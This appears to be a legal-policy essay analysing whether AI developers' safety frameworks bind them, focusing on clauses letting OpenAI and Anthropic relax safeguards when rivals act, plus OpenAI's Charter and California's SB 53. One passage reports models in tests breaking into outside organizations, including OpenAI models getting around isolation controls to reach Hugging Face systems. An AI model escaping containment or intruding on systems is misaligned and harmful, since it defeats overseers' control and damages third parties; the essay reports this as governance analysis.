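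Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Their description omits the rival's lack of safeguards and all three limits. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but complained that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

In the framework, OpenAI justified the clause by saying that a rival's unprotected system could significantly raise the risk of severe harm and would limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk. OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", which is what Marcus feared. In its list of changes, OpenAI also described the new approach as a way to reinforce responsible practices across the industry.

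The reasoning is partly sound, because a filter does little good if every would-be attacker can use another company's model. But some attackers will not know about the other model or will not be able to use it well, and an OpenAI model with weaker safeguards would give them another chance. OpenAI would have to account for this in any honest assessment of overall risk.

Marcus is right that OpenAI's commitments are not fixed, but section 4.3 is an odd choice of evidence because it is the most restricted of the ways OpenAI can lower a safeguard.

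### Easier ways to lower a safeguard

Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies have released and any public evidence of how they protect it. A rival's release can therefore affect how much protection OpenAI thinks is enough, even if no one uses section 4.3. Section 4.2 doesn't require the group to rigorously confirm anything, or OpenAI to announce that the rival made a difference or keep its safeguards above the rival's.

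The two sections can be read together, so that section 4.2 lets the group consider rivals when it estimates the risk from a particular model, and section 4.3 governs any decision to accept weaker safeguards than OpenAI would otherwise require. This reading gives the words "only if" an effect, and a court interpreting a contract would have good reason to prefer it. In practice, which section applies might depend on how the group words its decision. Section 4.2 would apply if the group concluded that "these safeguards are sufficient, given what is already available," and section 4.3 if it concluded that "we can now require less."

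The standard itself is also loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, describes the new version as clearly better than the old but not "much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance. OpenAI could weaken a filter without needing an exception, by maintaining that the remaining risk is still sufficiently small.

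The authority of OpenAI's leadership gives the company another way out of its commitments. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Under Appendix B, leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and may decide without the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review these decisions and the board can reverse them, but the board is part of OpenAI, so its oversight gives outsiders no claim.

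The scope of this exit depends on what leadership has the power to decide. On a narrow reading, leadership decides whether a model has met the standard but cannot waive it, since a High model "must have" sufficient safeguards. Suppose the group reported that a model's safeguards were inadequate and the chief executive released it anyway, without disputing the finding. That would violate the framework on the narrow reading, but on a wide reading the chief executive would have accepted the residual risk, as the framework allows. The narrow reading fits the word "must" better, but it offers little protection against a chief executive who disputes the finding.

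Finally, OpenAI can change the framework. OpenAI (2023) called the first version "a living document", and Appendix B of the second version does too. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and leadership decides on them. OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year, but it does not have to give notice before changing it. In *Asmus*, Pacific Bell had to give reasonable notice because its policy had become part of its managers' employment contracts. Without a contract, it is hard to see what would require OpenAI to do the same.

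OpenAI could therefore delete section 4.3, or the safeguard it protects, and then act the same day. A developer with these alternatives would seldom need to rely on what a rival had done.

### Is the framework a promise to anyone?

Parts of the framework read like promises, such as "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" and the phrase "must have". Other parts are weaker. OpenAI "expects" to update the framework, the Safety Advisory Group "will strive" to keep its recommendations targeted, and the examples of safeguards are "illustrative". A reasonable reader could conclude that OpenAI had committed itself to the main rule about High and Critical models. But OpenAI also calls the framework a "living document", so it has probably promised, at most, to follow the current version until it publishes another.

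Any promise in the framework would be to the groups OpenAI names in section 5, where it writes that it wants "the public, governments, and our industry peers" to be able to trust in its adherence. It asks these groups for trust, but it does not ask them to pay, promise or do anything in return, so there is no bargain. Reynolds, by comparison, used its certificates to get smokers to buy Camels.

For there to be a bargain, OpenAI would have to offer the commitment to get something in return, and someone would have to give that thing in exchange for the commitment. A customer who reads the framework and then subscribes to ChatGPT is paying for the service, not the commitment. There would be a bargain if a hospital group agreed to pay $2 million for two years' access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI promised in the same contract to apply version 2 of the framework as it stood on April 15, 2025.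 The hospital group would be a promisee, its payment would be consideration, and OpenAI could not change the terms by editing its website.

The contract would have to name a specific version of the framework. If OpenAI promised only to follow "its Preparedness Framework, as updated from time to time", it could still change the safeguards it owed the hospital by amending the framework. The hospital would also benefit from agreeing on a remedy, such as the right to cancel and recover part of its payment, because its financial loss from a weaker biological filter might be close to zero.

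Few readers who had no bargain with OpenAI could enforce the framework by showing that they had relied on it. An agency would be in a much better position if it had bargained for specified safeguards by agreeing to give OpenAI's models faster access to a government program.

OpenAI does provide for internal enforcement. Employees can report suspected violations, and the company commits to investigating them and taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates them. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard without confirming the trigger, an employee could report a real violation of the policy, but OpenAI would decide what to do about it.

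### A trigger that will probably occur

Suppose the hospital group has its contract, so that consideration matters. OpenAI's promise could still be short-lived, because many companies are building powerful models and just one careless competitor could meet the condition by releasing a dangerous one.

This illustration assumes an invented 70% chance each year that a rival will meet the trigger, independent of other years. The chance that the trigger has not occurred is 30% after one year and 9% (0.3 × 0.3) after two. If the risk is spread evenly over time, there is an even chance that the trigger will occur within the first seven months. The yearly chance can be this high without any single rival being especially reckless. Five rivals that each have a 21% chance of meeting the trigger in a year give a combined chance of about 70%.

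On these assumptions, OpenAI's full duty has only a 9% chance of lasting through the two-year contract, but the promise is still not illusory. A seller who says "I will sell you my car on Friday unless it rains on Thursday" has made a promise even in a town where it rains on seven Thursdays out of ten, because he has to sell if Thursday is dry.

Courts ask only whether a promise has some value, partly because they are badly placed to judge how much. The hospital group may care a great deal about the first few months, when it is connecting the model to its own systems, and it may have got a discount because the promise was weak. A judge looking back after the trigger occurred could easily think the promise worthless, although neither side knew when they signed that the trigger would occur. More simply, the rule against illusory promises is about whether someone made a commitment, and someone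 who took on a 30% chance of having to perform did make one. Courts can deal with grossly unfair bargains through unconscionability.

The 9% figure also understates how much of the promise remains. It is the chance that OpenAI's duty to keep its full safeguards lasts two years, but section 4.3 still binds OpenAI after the trigger occurs. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release. If only half of such releases could be confirmed, the yearly chance that OpenAI could lower its safeguards would fall from 70% to 35%, and the full duty would have a 42% chance of lasting two years. Even when it could lower its safeguards, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival.

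The same point helps if OpenAI knew, when it made its promise, that a rival had already met the condition for lowering safeguards. Under section 76, that knowledge would defeat a promise that simply ended with the rival's release, but not section 4.3, because OpenAI still could not lower the safeguard silently or go below the rival's level.

A 9% chance is still unattractive to someone who wants two years of protection. A buyer or a regulator should therefore ask how likely the trigger is, even though a court deciding whether there was consideration would not.

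### Rival models in 2025 and 2026

A rival meets the trigger only if its model is capable enough and its safeguards are weak. OpenAI's own progress suggests roughly when that capability came within reach. OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the company's first deployment of a model it treated as High in cybersecurity to February 2026. A rival at about the same level could have met the trigger over biology from about the middle of 2025 and over cybersecurity from early 2026.

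It is much harder to establish that a rival's safeguards were not comparable. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn in April 2025 that AI developers were launching models before, or entirely without, the documentation they had promised. A company that released a High model in this way would be a natural suspect. But a missing safety report does not prove that the safeguards are missing, and OpenAI could not rigorously confirm the trigger from the silence alone. (Goldman and Kahn gave OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 as an example of a model released without a report.)

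Models from Anthropic and Meta look like the strongest 2026 candidates on capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that both companies disclosed incidents in which their models got into real organizations during tests. For section 4.3, the companies need not have released those models, since developing one is enough. Breaking into a real organization suggests considerable skill, but some organizations are not well defended, and the High threshold calls for attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

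These incidents are poor evidence about safeguards, however, because developers often relax safeguards in such tests to find out what a model can do. In one test, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to isolate them. Such an accident shows that a company failed to contain a model during a test, but it does not show that the company's released products lack comparable protection. The incidents alone would therefore not justify OpenAI in using the clause.

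A clearer case would be a High model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. OpenAI's framework lists three ways to stop malicious users: making the model refuse, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to trusted users. A developer that publishes the weights largely gives up monitoring and access limits, and users can often train away the refusals.

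OpenAI expects dangerous capabilities to spread. Its cybersecurity action plan predicts that advanced cyber capability will not stay with a few American companies for long, and its *Strengthening cyber resilience* anticipates that cyber misuse "may be viable from any frontier model in the industry". If these predictions are right, the trigger's capability condition will soon be easy to meet, and whether OpenAI can lower its safeguards will depend on whether the rival's are comparable. But OpenAI has also urged governments to act "before cyber offensive capabilities become widely available", which suggests that it did not think they already were.

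There is no sign that OpenAI has ever invoked section 4.3, and doing so properly would have involved a public acknowledgement. The most obvious occasion was the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was holding back its most capable model at considerable cost. Its statements about that model on August 7, August 18 and September 1 described stronger safeguards and did not cite any rival's release as a reason for weaker ones. OpenAI could still have taken rivals into account under section 4.2 without a separate announcement.

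### The framework under revision

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It tightened its security controls and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

This was a real sacrifice, and OpenAI made it although probably no one could have sued to force it to. It is less certain that OpenAI did everything the framework required. For a model with Critical cyber capability, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only part of the work. It could answer that on August 7 it did not yet know that Astra was Critical, and that its new controls met the required standard. That may well be correct, but this requirement is definite enough for someone to check whether OpenAI complied, unlike "sufficiently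 minimize".

Eleven days later OpenAI announced a larger change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it needed "a broader approach" that extended beyond the current framework, and would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite and traced it to Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. Both causes were events at OpenAI, and the company could start changing the document without a competitor doing anything first. OpenAI did not mention section 4.3 in its announcement.

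OpenAI kept using the old framework in the meantime. On September 1, it concluded that Astra was its first Critical model, using a definition of "Critical" that matches version 2's almost word for word. It also judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, also applies the Preparedness Framework.

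In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It seems not to have done so. This broke no promise, because "we expect to" only reports a plan, like "I plan to sell you my car", but it shows how little a reader could rely on such wording.

By late 2026 there was still no sign of a replacement for the Preparedness Framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI proposed that developers document their evidence of safety before continuing large training runs, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It is unclear whether that framework would replace the Preparedness Framework or exist alongside it. No post listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 has a title announcing a new version. On November 18 OpenAI published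 *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it presented as an explanation of its safeguards from training to deployment, not as a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI did make the April 2025 version less prominent. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, found on August 19 that OpenAI's safety page no longer featured it among its main resources. But removing the link did not withdraw the framework, and OpenAI was still applying it in September. In May, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework about its legal obligations, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

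Section 4.3 therefore appears to have remained in force, unused, while OpenAI worked on what comes next. Removing the clause would not necessarily make the framework stricter, even if its critics welcomed the change. If OpenAI deleted section 4.3 and kept section 4.2, it could still consider rivals' releases when deciding how much protection is enough, but it would no longer have to confirm what the rivals had done, tell the public, or keep its own safeguards above theirs.

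## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic once had a clause much like OpenAI's section 4.3, in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy took effect on May 14, 2025, a month after OpenAI's second framework. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

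The policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These had to protect the model against misuse and against theft by criminals and most other attackers. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance. If no substitute worked, it would withdraw the model or, where the danger was theft, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of equally capable models until it met the security standard.

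These duties were definite. If Anthropic had knowingly kept selling a model above the threshold with neither the safeguards nor a substitute, it would have violated its policy, whatever its competitors were doing.

### The exception for careless rivals

Footnote 17 covered the case where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, "such that their actions pose a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

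Anthropic's clause was looser than OpenAI's in most respects. Anthropic could act on a forecast about the rival, without rigorous confirmation, and could lower its safeguards to the rival's level or below. But Anthropic's clause imposed a duty to lobby for regulation, which OpenAI's does not.

The footnote's position matters more than its wording. Anthropic attached it to the paragraph on policy changes. Under that paragraph, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose amendments and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, and Anthropic must publish the new text before it takes effect. The footnote therefore reads as an example of why Anthropic might amend the policy. It gave Anthropic no new permission, and it did not limit amendments to the situation it describes.

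Anthropic could still have violated the footnote by lowering a safeguard for this reason and keeping quiet about the overall risk, but the footnote probably added no other constraint.

### The February 2026 amendment

Anthropic amended the policy on February 24, 2026, without relying on the footnote. Until then, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

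Anthropic called the difficulty a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

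That admission described a world in which a careful developer has paused and careless ones have not, which could hardly have arisen because Anthropic had not paused. Footnote 17 required only that a rival be passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posing a serious risk. But Anthropic did not say, in the new policy or its announcement, that this had happened. It changed the commitment because of what it expected competitors to do. This is much like a seller who promises to sell his car on Friday unless it rains on Thursday, then rewrites the promise on Wednesday after reading the forecast.

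The trigger therefore did not hold Anthropic to its commitment. Anthropic had never promised to amend the policy *only* if a rival behaved badly, so, as in *Asmus*, the stated condition did not limit the power to withdraw. The episode is good evidence that a trigger does little to bind a promisor who can still amend freely, but a trigger that restricted amendments might have bound Anthropic.

Anthropic still says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help make known biological or chemical weapons, with no exception based on competitors. On the most immediate danger, the new policy therefore depends less on competitors than the old one did, although a footnote describes this part of the policy as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, which leaves its exact status unclear. Anthropic gave up the promise to hold back more capable future models until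 it could make them safe by itself.

The reasoning of footnote 17 also survived, as a disclosure rule. If Anthropic decides that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The description goes in one of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had followed this rule much more easily than whether its argument was right.

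### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

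Governments had also been slow to act, and one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

None of this is the event in footnote 17. The last reason is closer to DiBenedetto's clause, which let him cancel his purchase if he was *unable* to pay. But Anthropic was predicting that it would be unable to meet the higher standards, and under version 2.2 it had already committed to stop training if it could not meet a security standard. Its real objection was to stopping while its competitors continued. That may be a good objection, since a pause that only lets a careless rival take the lead protects nobody, but Anthropic could have raised it when it made the promise.

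Anthropic deserves some credit for changing its commitment openly. Version 2.2 left most of the safeguards above ASL-3 undefined, so the company could have kept the same promise on paper and made it require much less by writing the missing standards to be easy to meet. Anthropic said that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

### Karnofsky's defense and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, defended it in an essay. He had always seen the original policy as a first version of a new kind of risk management, and had expected fundamental changes. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if its competitors did not, and said the company was responsible for that impression.

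Karnofsky had also written earlier that voluntary commitments of this kind could include escape clauses that applied when a developer that had not made them was close to building more capable models. He had hoped the commitments would lead to regulation covering everyone. Political support for slowing AI down had fallen well short of his hopes, so he thought much of the original plan was no longer workable.

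Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had described the policy differently. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had said that it bound the company. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause, and said that people had made career decisions because of that promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made plans based on those promises.

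A claim based on reliance would need those specifics. Suppose an engineer turned down a better-paid job in 2024 after an Anthropic manager told her that the company would pause even if nobody else did. She could identify the promise and show the pay she lost by relying on it. She would still have to explain why she expected the promise to last when the written policy let the board change it. Even if she won, a court would probably award her lost pay rather than order Anthropic to pause.

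The two sides also disagreed about whether the old policy had made clear when Anthropic would pause. One defender said that it had, and that changing the text later was a separate matter. A critic answered that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it wise, since they could rewrite the policy if they did not. Both descriptions are accurate, but the critic's is more useful for deciding how far to rely on the policy. Karnofsky's escape clause would have given the public more assurance if it had been the only way out of the commitment, because Anthropic would then have had to identify a rival that met the clause's condition.

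### Appendix A in version 3.4

Version 3.0 also introduced commitments, in Appendix A, that depend on competitors in a different way. Their latest text is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Duty | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
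| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" | Match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed | None stated |
| General upleveling | A competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | None stated |

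In the first scenario, Anthropic would violate the policy if it knew it was well ahead and released a highly capable model without a serious argument that the model was safe. The duty is strongest here because Anthropic loses least by delaying when no competitor is close behind.

In the second scenario, Anthropic must keep up with careful rivals. It is unclear whether Anthropic must match the best of them or only their general level. Either way, it must do so only "as far as we can tell" after making its best efforts to assess them. A violation would be easiest to prove if Anthropic never assessed them. The duty presumably ends if a careless newcomer builds a highly capable model, because then not every competitor with such a model would have a strong case.

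General upleveling is the weakest duty but the most likely to arise, because it applies to models of any capability and one careful competitor is enough to trigger it. If a rival published a cheap new filter that stopped far more dangerous requests than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to try to match it. It would not have to succeed, just as a buyer who must apply for a mortgage does not have to get one. But assigning no engineers to the problem for a year would be hard to call a significant effort. Anthropic's best defense would be that matching the filter would have cost it more than it cost the rival, which few outsiders could check.

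### When the event starts the duty

In the older arrangement, footnote 17, a competitor's conduct could relax a duty that already existed, as in a promise to sell a car unless it rains. Appendix A, the newer one, makes a competitor's conduct the start of a duty, as in a promise to sell the car if it rains. Under Section 76 of the Restatement, either kind of promise can be consideration as long as the promisor does not know that the condition cannot occur.

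The first scenario also depends on Anthropic's own conduct, because it applies only if Anthropic develops a highly capable model. Section 76 treats such a condition, like Scott's purchase of the ship, as a choice between alternatives. Anthropic can either not build the model, or build it and accept the duty to contain the risk. Someone worried about dangerous AI would bargain for either, so the promise satisfies section 77(a).

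When nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI must still keep its safeguards, but Anthropic has no duty under Appendix A. OpenAI is released only once it can confirm that a rival has met its trigger, whereas Anthropic's duty begins only once it has clear or strong evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

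The burden of proof would probably also shift to the promisee. The defendants in *Gray v. Gardner* had to prove the event that would end their duty, but a party claiming that a duty has begun normally has to prove the event that triggered it. A promisee suing under Appendix A would therefore need evidence about Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic.

A single careless company can also defeat the second scenario. Suppose that Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models:

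- If all three rivals can make a strong safety case, Anthropic has to match them, and must delay if it cannot.
- If two can and the third plainly cannot, Anthropic has no duty to delay.
- If Anthropic cannot tell whether the third can, it still has no duty to delay.

The condition might not be met even if Anthropic's rivals were quite responsible. If there were five rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of having a strong case, the chance that all five did would be about 33% (0.8⁵). Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them.

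Anthropic thus commits to delay if it is far ahead or if its serious competitors are all careful, but not in the situation it thought likely in February, in which some developers continue development without strong protections. This limit does not make the promise illusory, since Anthropic did not know that either of the first two situations was impossible. Given its forecast, however, the duty to delay will probably seldom apply.

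### "Until and unless we no longer believe"

Only the first scenario has a stated end point. Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic has little control over whether a competitor catches up, but it decides whether one has. It also decides what counts as a significant lead, since the policy gives no number of months or other measure.

The condition that ends the duty to delay is much easier to satisfy than the one that triggers it. The duty begins only when Anthropic has *clear evidence* that nobody else is close, but it ends when Anthropic stops *believing* it has a lead. Honest doubt would be enough, so if a rumor of a rival's breakthrough left Anthropic unsure whether it was still ahead, the delay could end without Anthropic confirming anything.

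Delaying also shrinks the lead that the duty to delay depends on. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and regards three months as the smallest significant lead. If it stopped work entirely and its rivals continued at the same speed, its duty would end after five months. This is presumably intentional, since Anthropic wanted to use its lead for safety without falling behind. But it means Anthropic promises to give up only part of its lead, even if the model is still not safe by then.

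The duty is still real under the reasoning in *Mattei*, because Anthropic would have to hold the belief honestly. A promisee would have a strong case if Anthropic released the model in the second month while it still estimated internally that it was six months ahead. Statements to investors could also help the promisee. If a company told shareholders in March that it was a year ahead, and in April that it no longer believed it had a significant lead, it would have to explain what had changed.

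Anthropic could tighten the clause without promising to wait forever. The clause could require the same clear evidence to end a pause as to begin one, or require Anthropic to publish its reasons before resuming.

### Has the first scenario begun?

Both commitments to delay use the term "highly capable", which covers a model if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If ordinary progress amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

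By November 2026 Anthropic had concluded that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which the company based this conclusion on the models it expected to develop and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this.

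It is unclear whether this satisfies the first half of the first scenario. The trigger requires a highly capable *model* that exists or will exist imminently, while the second route to the threshold concerns the pace of research across several models. Anthropic could say that it expects such a model, but not imminently. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or when they will arrive, and that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic would settle the question itself, because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means.

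The other half of the trigger seems further from being met. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data when it reviewed the company's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still concludes only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. If an invited reviewer with private data cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that no rival will soon cross it.

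METR's doubt does not show that Anthropic judged dishonestly in August, because the honest-judgment test allows a promisor to disagree with a competent outsider. The review is still useful to a regulator because it records what evidence existed and how an expert read it at the time.

Anthropic can also change the trigger without amending Appendix A, by revising the threshold. In July it revised the threshold so that it is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway improvement, in which better AI produces even faster progress. The purpose is sensible and the company recorded the change openly, but the revision narrowed the circumstances in which the duties to delay could begin. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has been able to publish an amendment on the day it takes effect,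 whereas version 2.2 required publication beforehand.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an older promise of this type in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project if the project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

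As in Appendix A, a competitor's conduct triggers the duty in OpenAI's Charter, and a careless competitor does not trigger it. But the Charter requires a much bigger sacrifice. OpenAI would have to stop competing, while Anthropic, in its second scenario, must match the precautions of its careful rivals but can keep competing with them.

The Charter gives two years only as an example, so the figure is less precise than it looks beside Anthropic's "soon", and people can disagree widely about such forecasts. OpenAI would also have to decide whether its competitor was value-aligned. A company that has spent billions trying to win has an obvious reason to doubt its rival's values, and a promisee would find that doubt harder to test than a claim about a model's abilities.

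The promised conduct is only partly definite. If OpenAI acknowledged that the trigger had occurred and began training a larger model the next month, a court could find that it had failed to stop competing. The court would struggle to decide how much help OpenAI owed, because OpenAI left that to future agreements. Even so, OpenAI cannot override the Charter at will, since it would break its word if it accepted that a careful project was about to succeed and kept racing against it.

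### The delays of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down, although none of its competitor scenarios had clearly occurred. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive, said that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model.) Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

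Neither delay appears to carry a competitor condition. Amodei calls them "voluntary and unilateral". The first has a minimum length and the second depends on Anthropic's own filters, so a rival's release alone would not end either. He describes them as first steps toward following a set of principles that he wants Congress to enact, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He does not present the delays as duties under Appendix A.

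The policy allowed the delays. In April, Anthropic had clarified that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to. The delays are also consistent with the February amendment, in which Anthropic said that it could not commit to acting alone but did not rule out doing so. They weaken the argument that a company in a race cannot realistically stop by itself, though six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause.

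Neither delay was part of a bargain, but the delay in pretraining is a firmer promise than the release pause. If Anthropic began pretraining the model in mid-December, anyone who learned of it could say that the company had broken its word. The release pause lasts until Anthropic judges that its filters are good enough.

Amodei also says in passing that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This statement has no exception for competitors, so on its face it goes further than anything in Appendix A. But it depends on what Anthropic believes about the whole technology, and it has no test, date or procedure attached. An outsider could hardly ever show that Anthropic had come to believe AI could not be built safely and had carried on anyway.

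Amodei hopes to formalize the steps over time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap had already set January 15, 2027 as the target date for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, roadmap goals are public targets and "not hard commitments", so Anthropic could miss the date without breaking a promise.

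His other proposals could make Appendix A more useful. They include outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If its competitors did the same and the evaluators could share their findings, Anthropic could obtain strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards much more easily, which would make it much harder to claim that it did not know whether its duty had begun.

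## California's SB 53: a framework the developer must follow

Almost nobody has bargained for the commitments in OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety policies. But since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, even if nobody gave them anything in return. The wording of an override clause can therefore matter even when there is no contract.

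The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, imposes its main duties on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

- write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including how it assesses dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and updates the framework;
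- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with the framework.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

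A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to missing documents and misleading statements. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. The Legislature did not specify whether a month without a safeguard counts as a single violation or as a separate violation for each day.

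SB 53's rule against misleading statements has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but its duty to comply with the framework does not. A developer that lowered a safeguard because it sincerely but wrongly believed a rival had released a dangerous model would have no excuse under the statute. The developer's own framework might excuse it, if the override clause depends only on what the developer concluded.

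### Why consideration drops out

Courts use consideration to decide which private promises to enforce. SB 53 itself requires a developer to follow its framework, so the Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone gave something in exchange for the framework or relied on it.

Even under SB 53, an illusory promise may contain nothing the promisor could break, which is Williston's other difficulty with such promises. Suppose a law required every car seller to post his terms and keep to them. A seller who posted "I will sell on Friday unless it rains on Thursday" would break the law if he refused to sell after a dry Thursday. A seller who posted "I will sell on Friday unless I change my mind" could refuse every buyer without breaking it.

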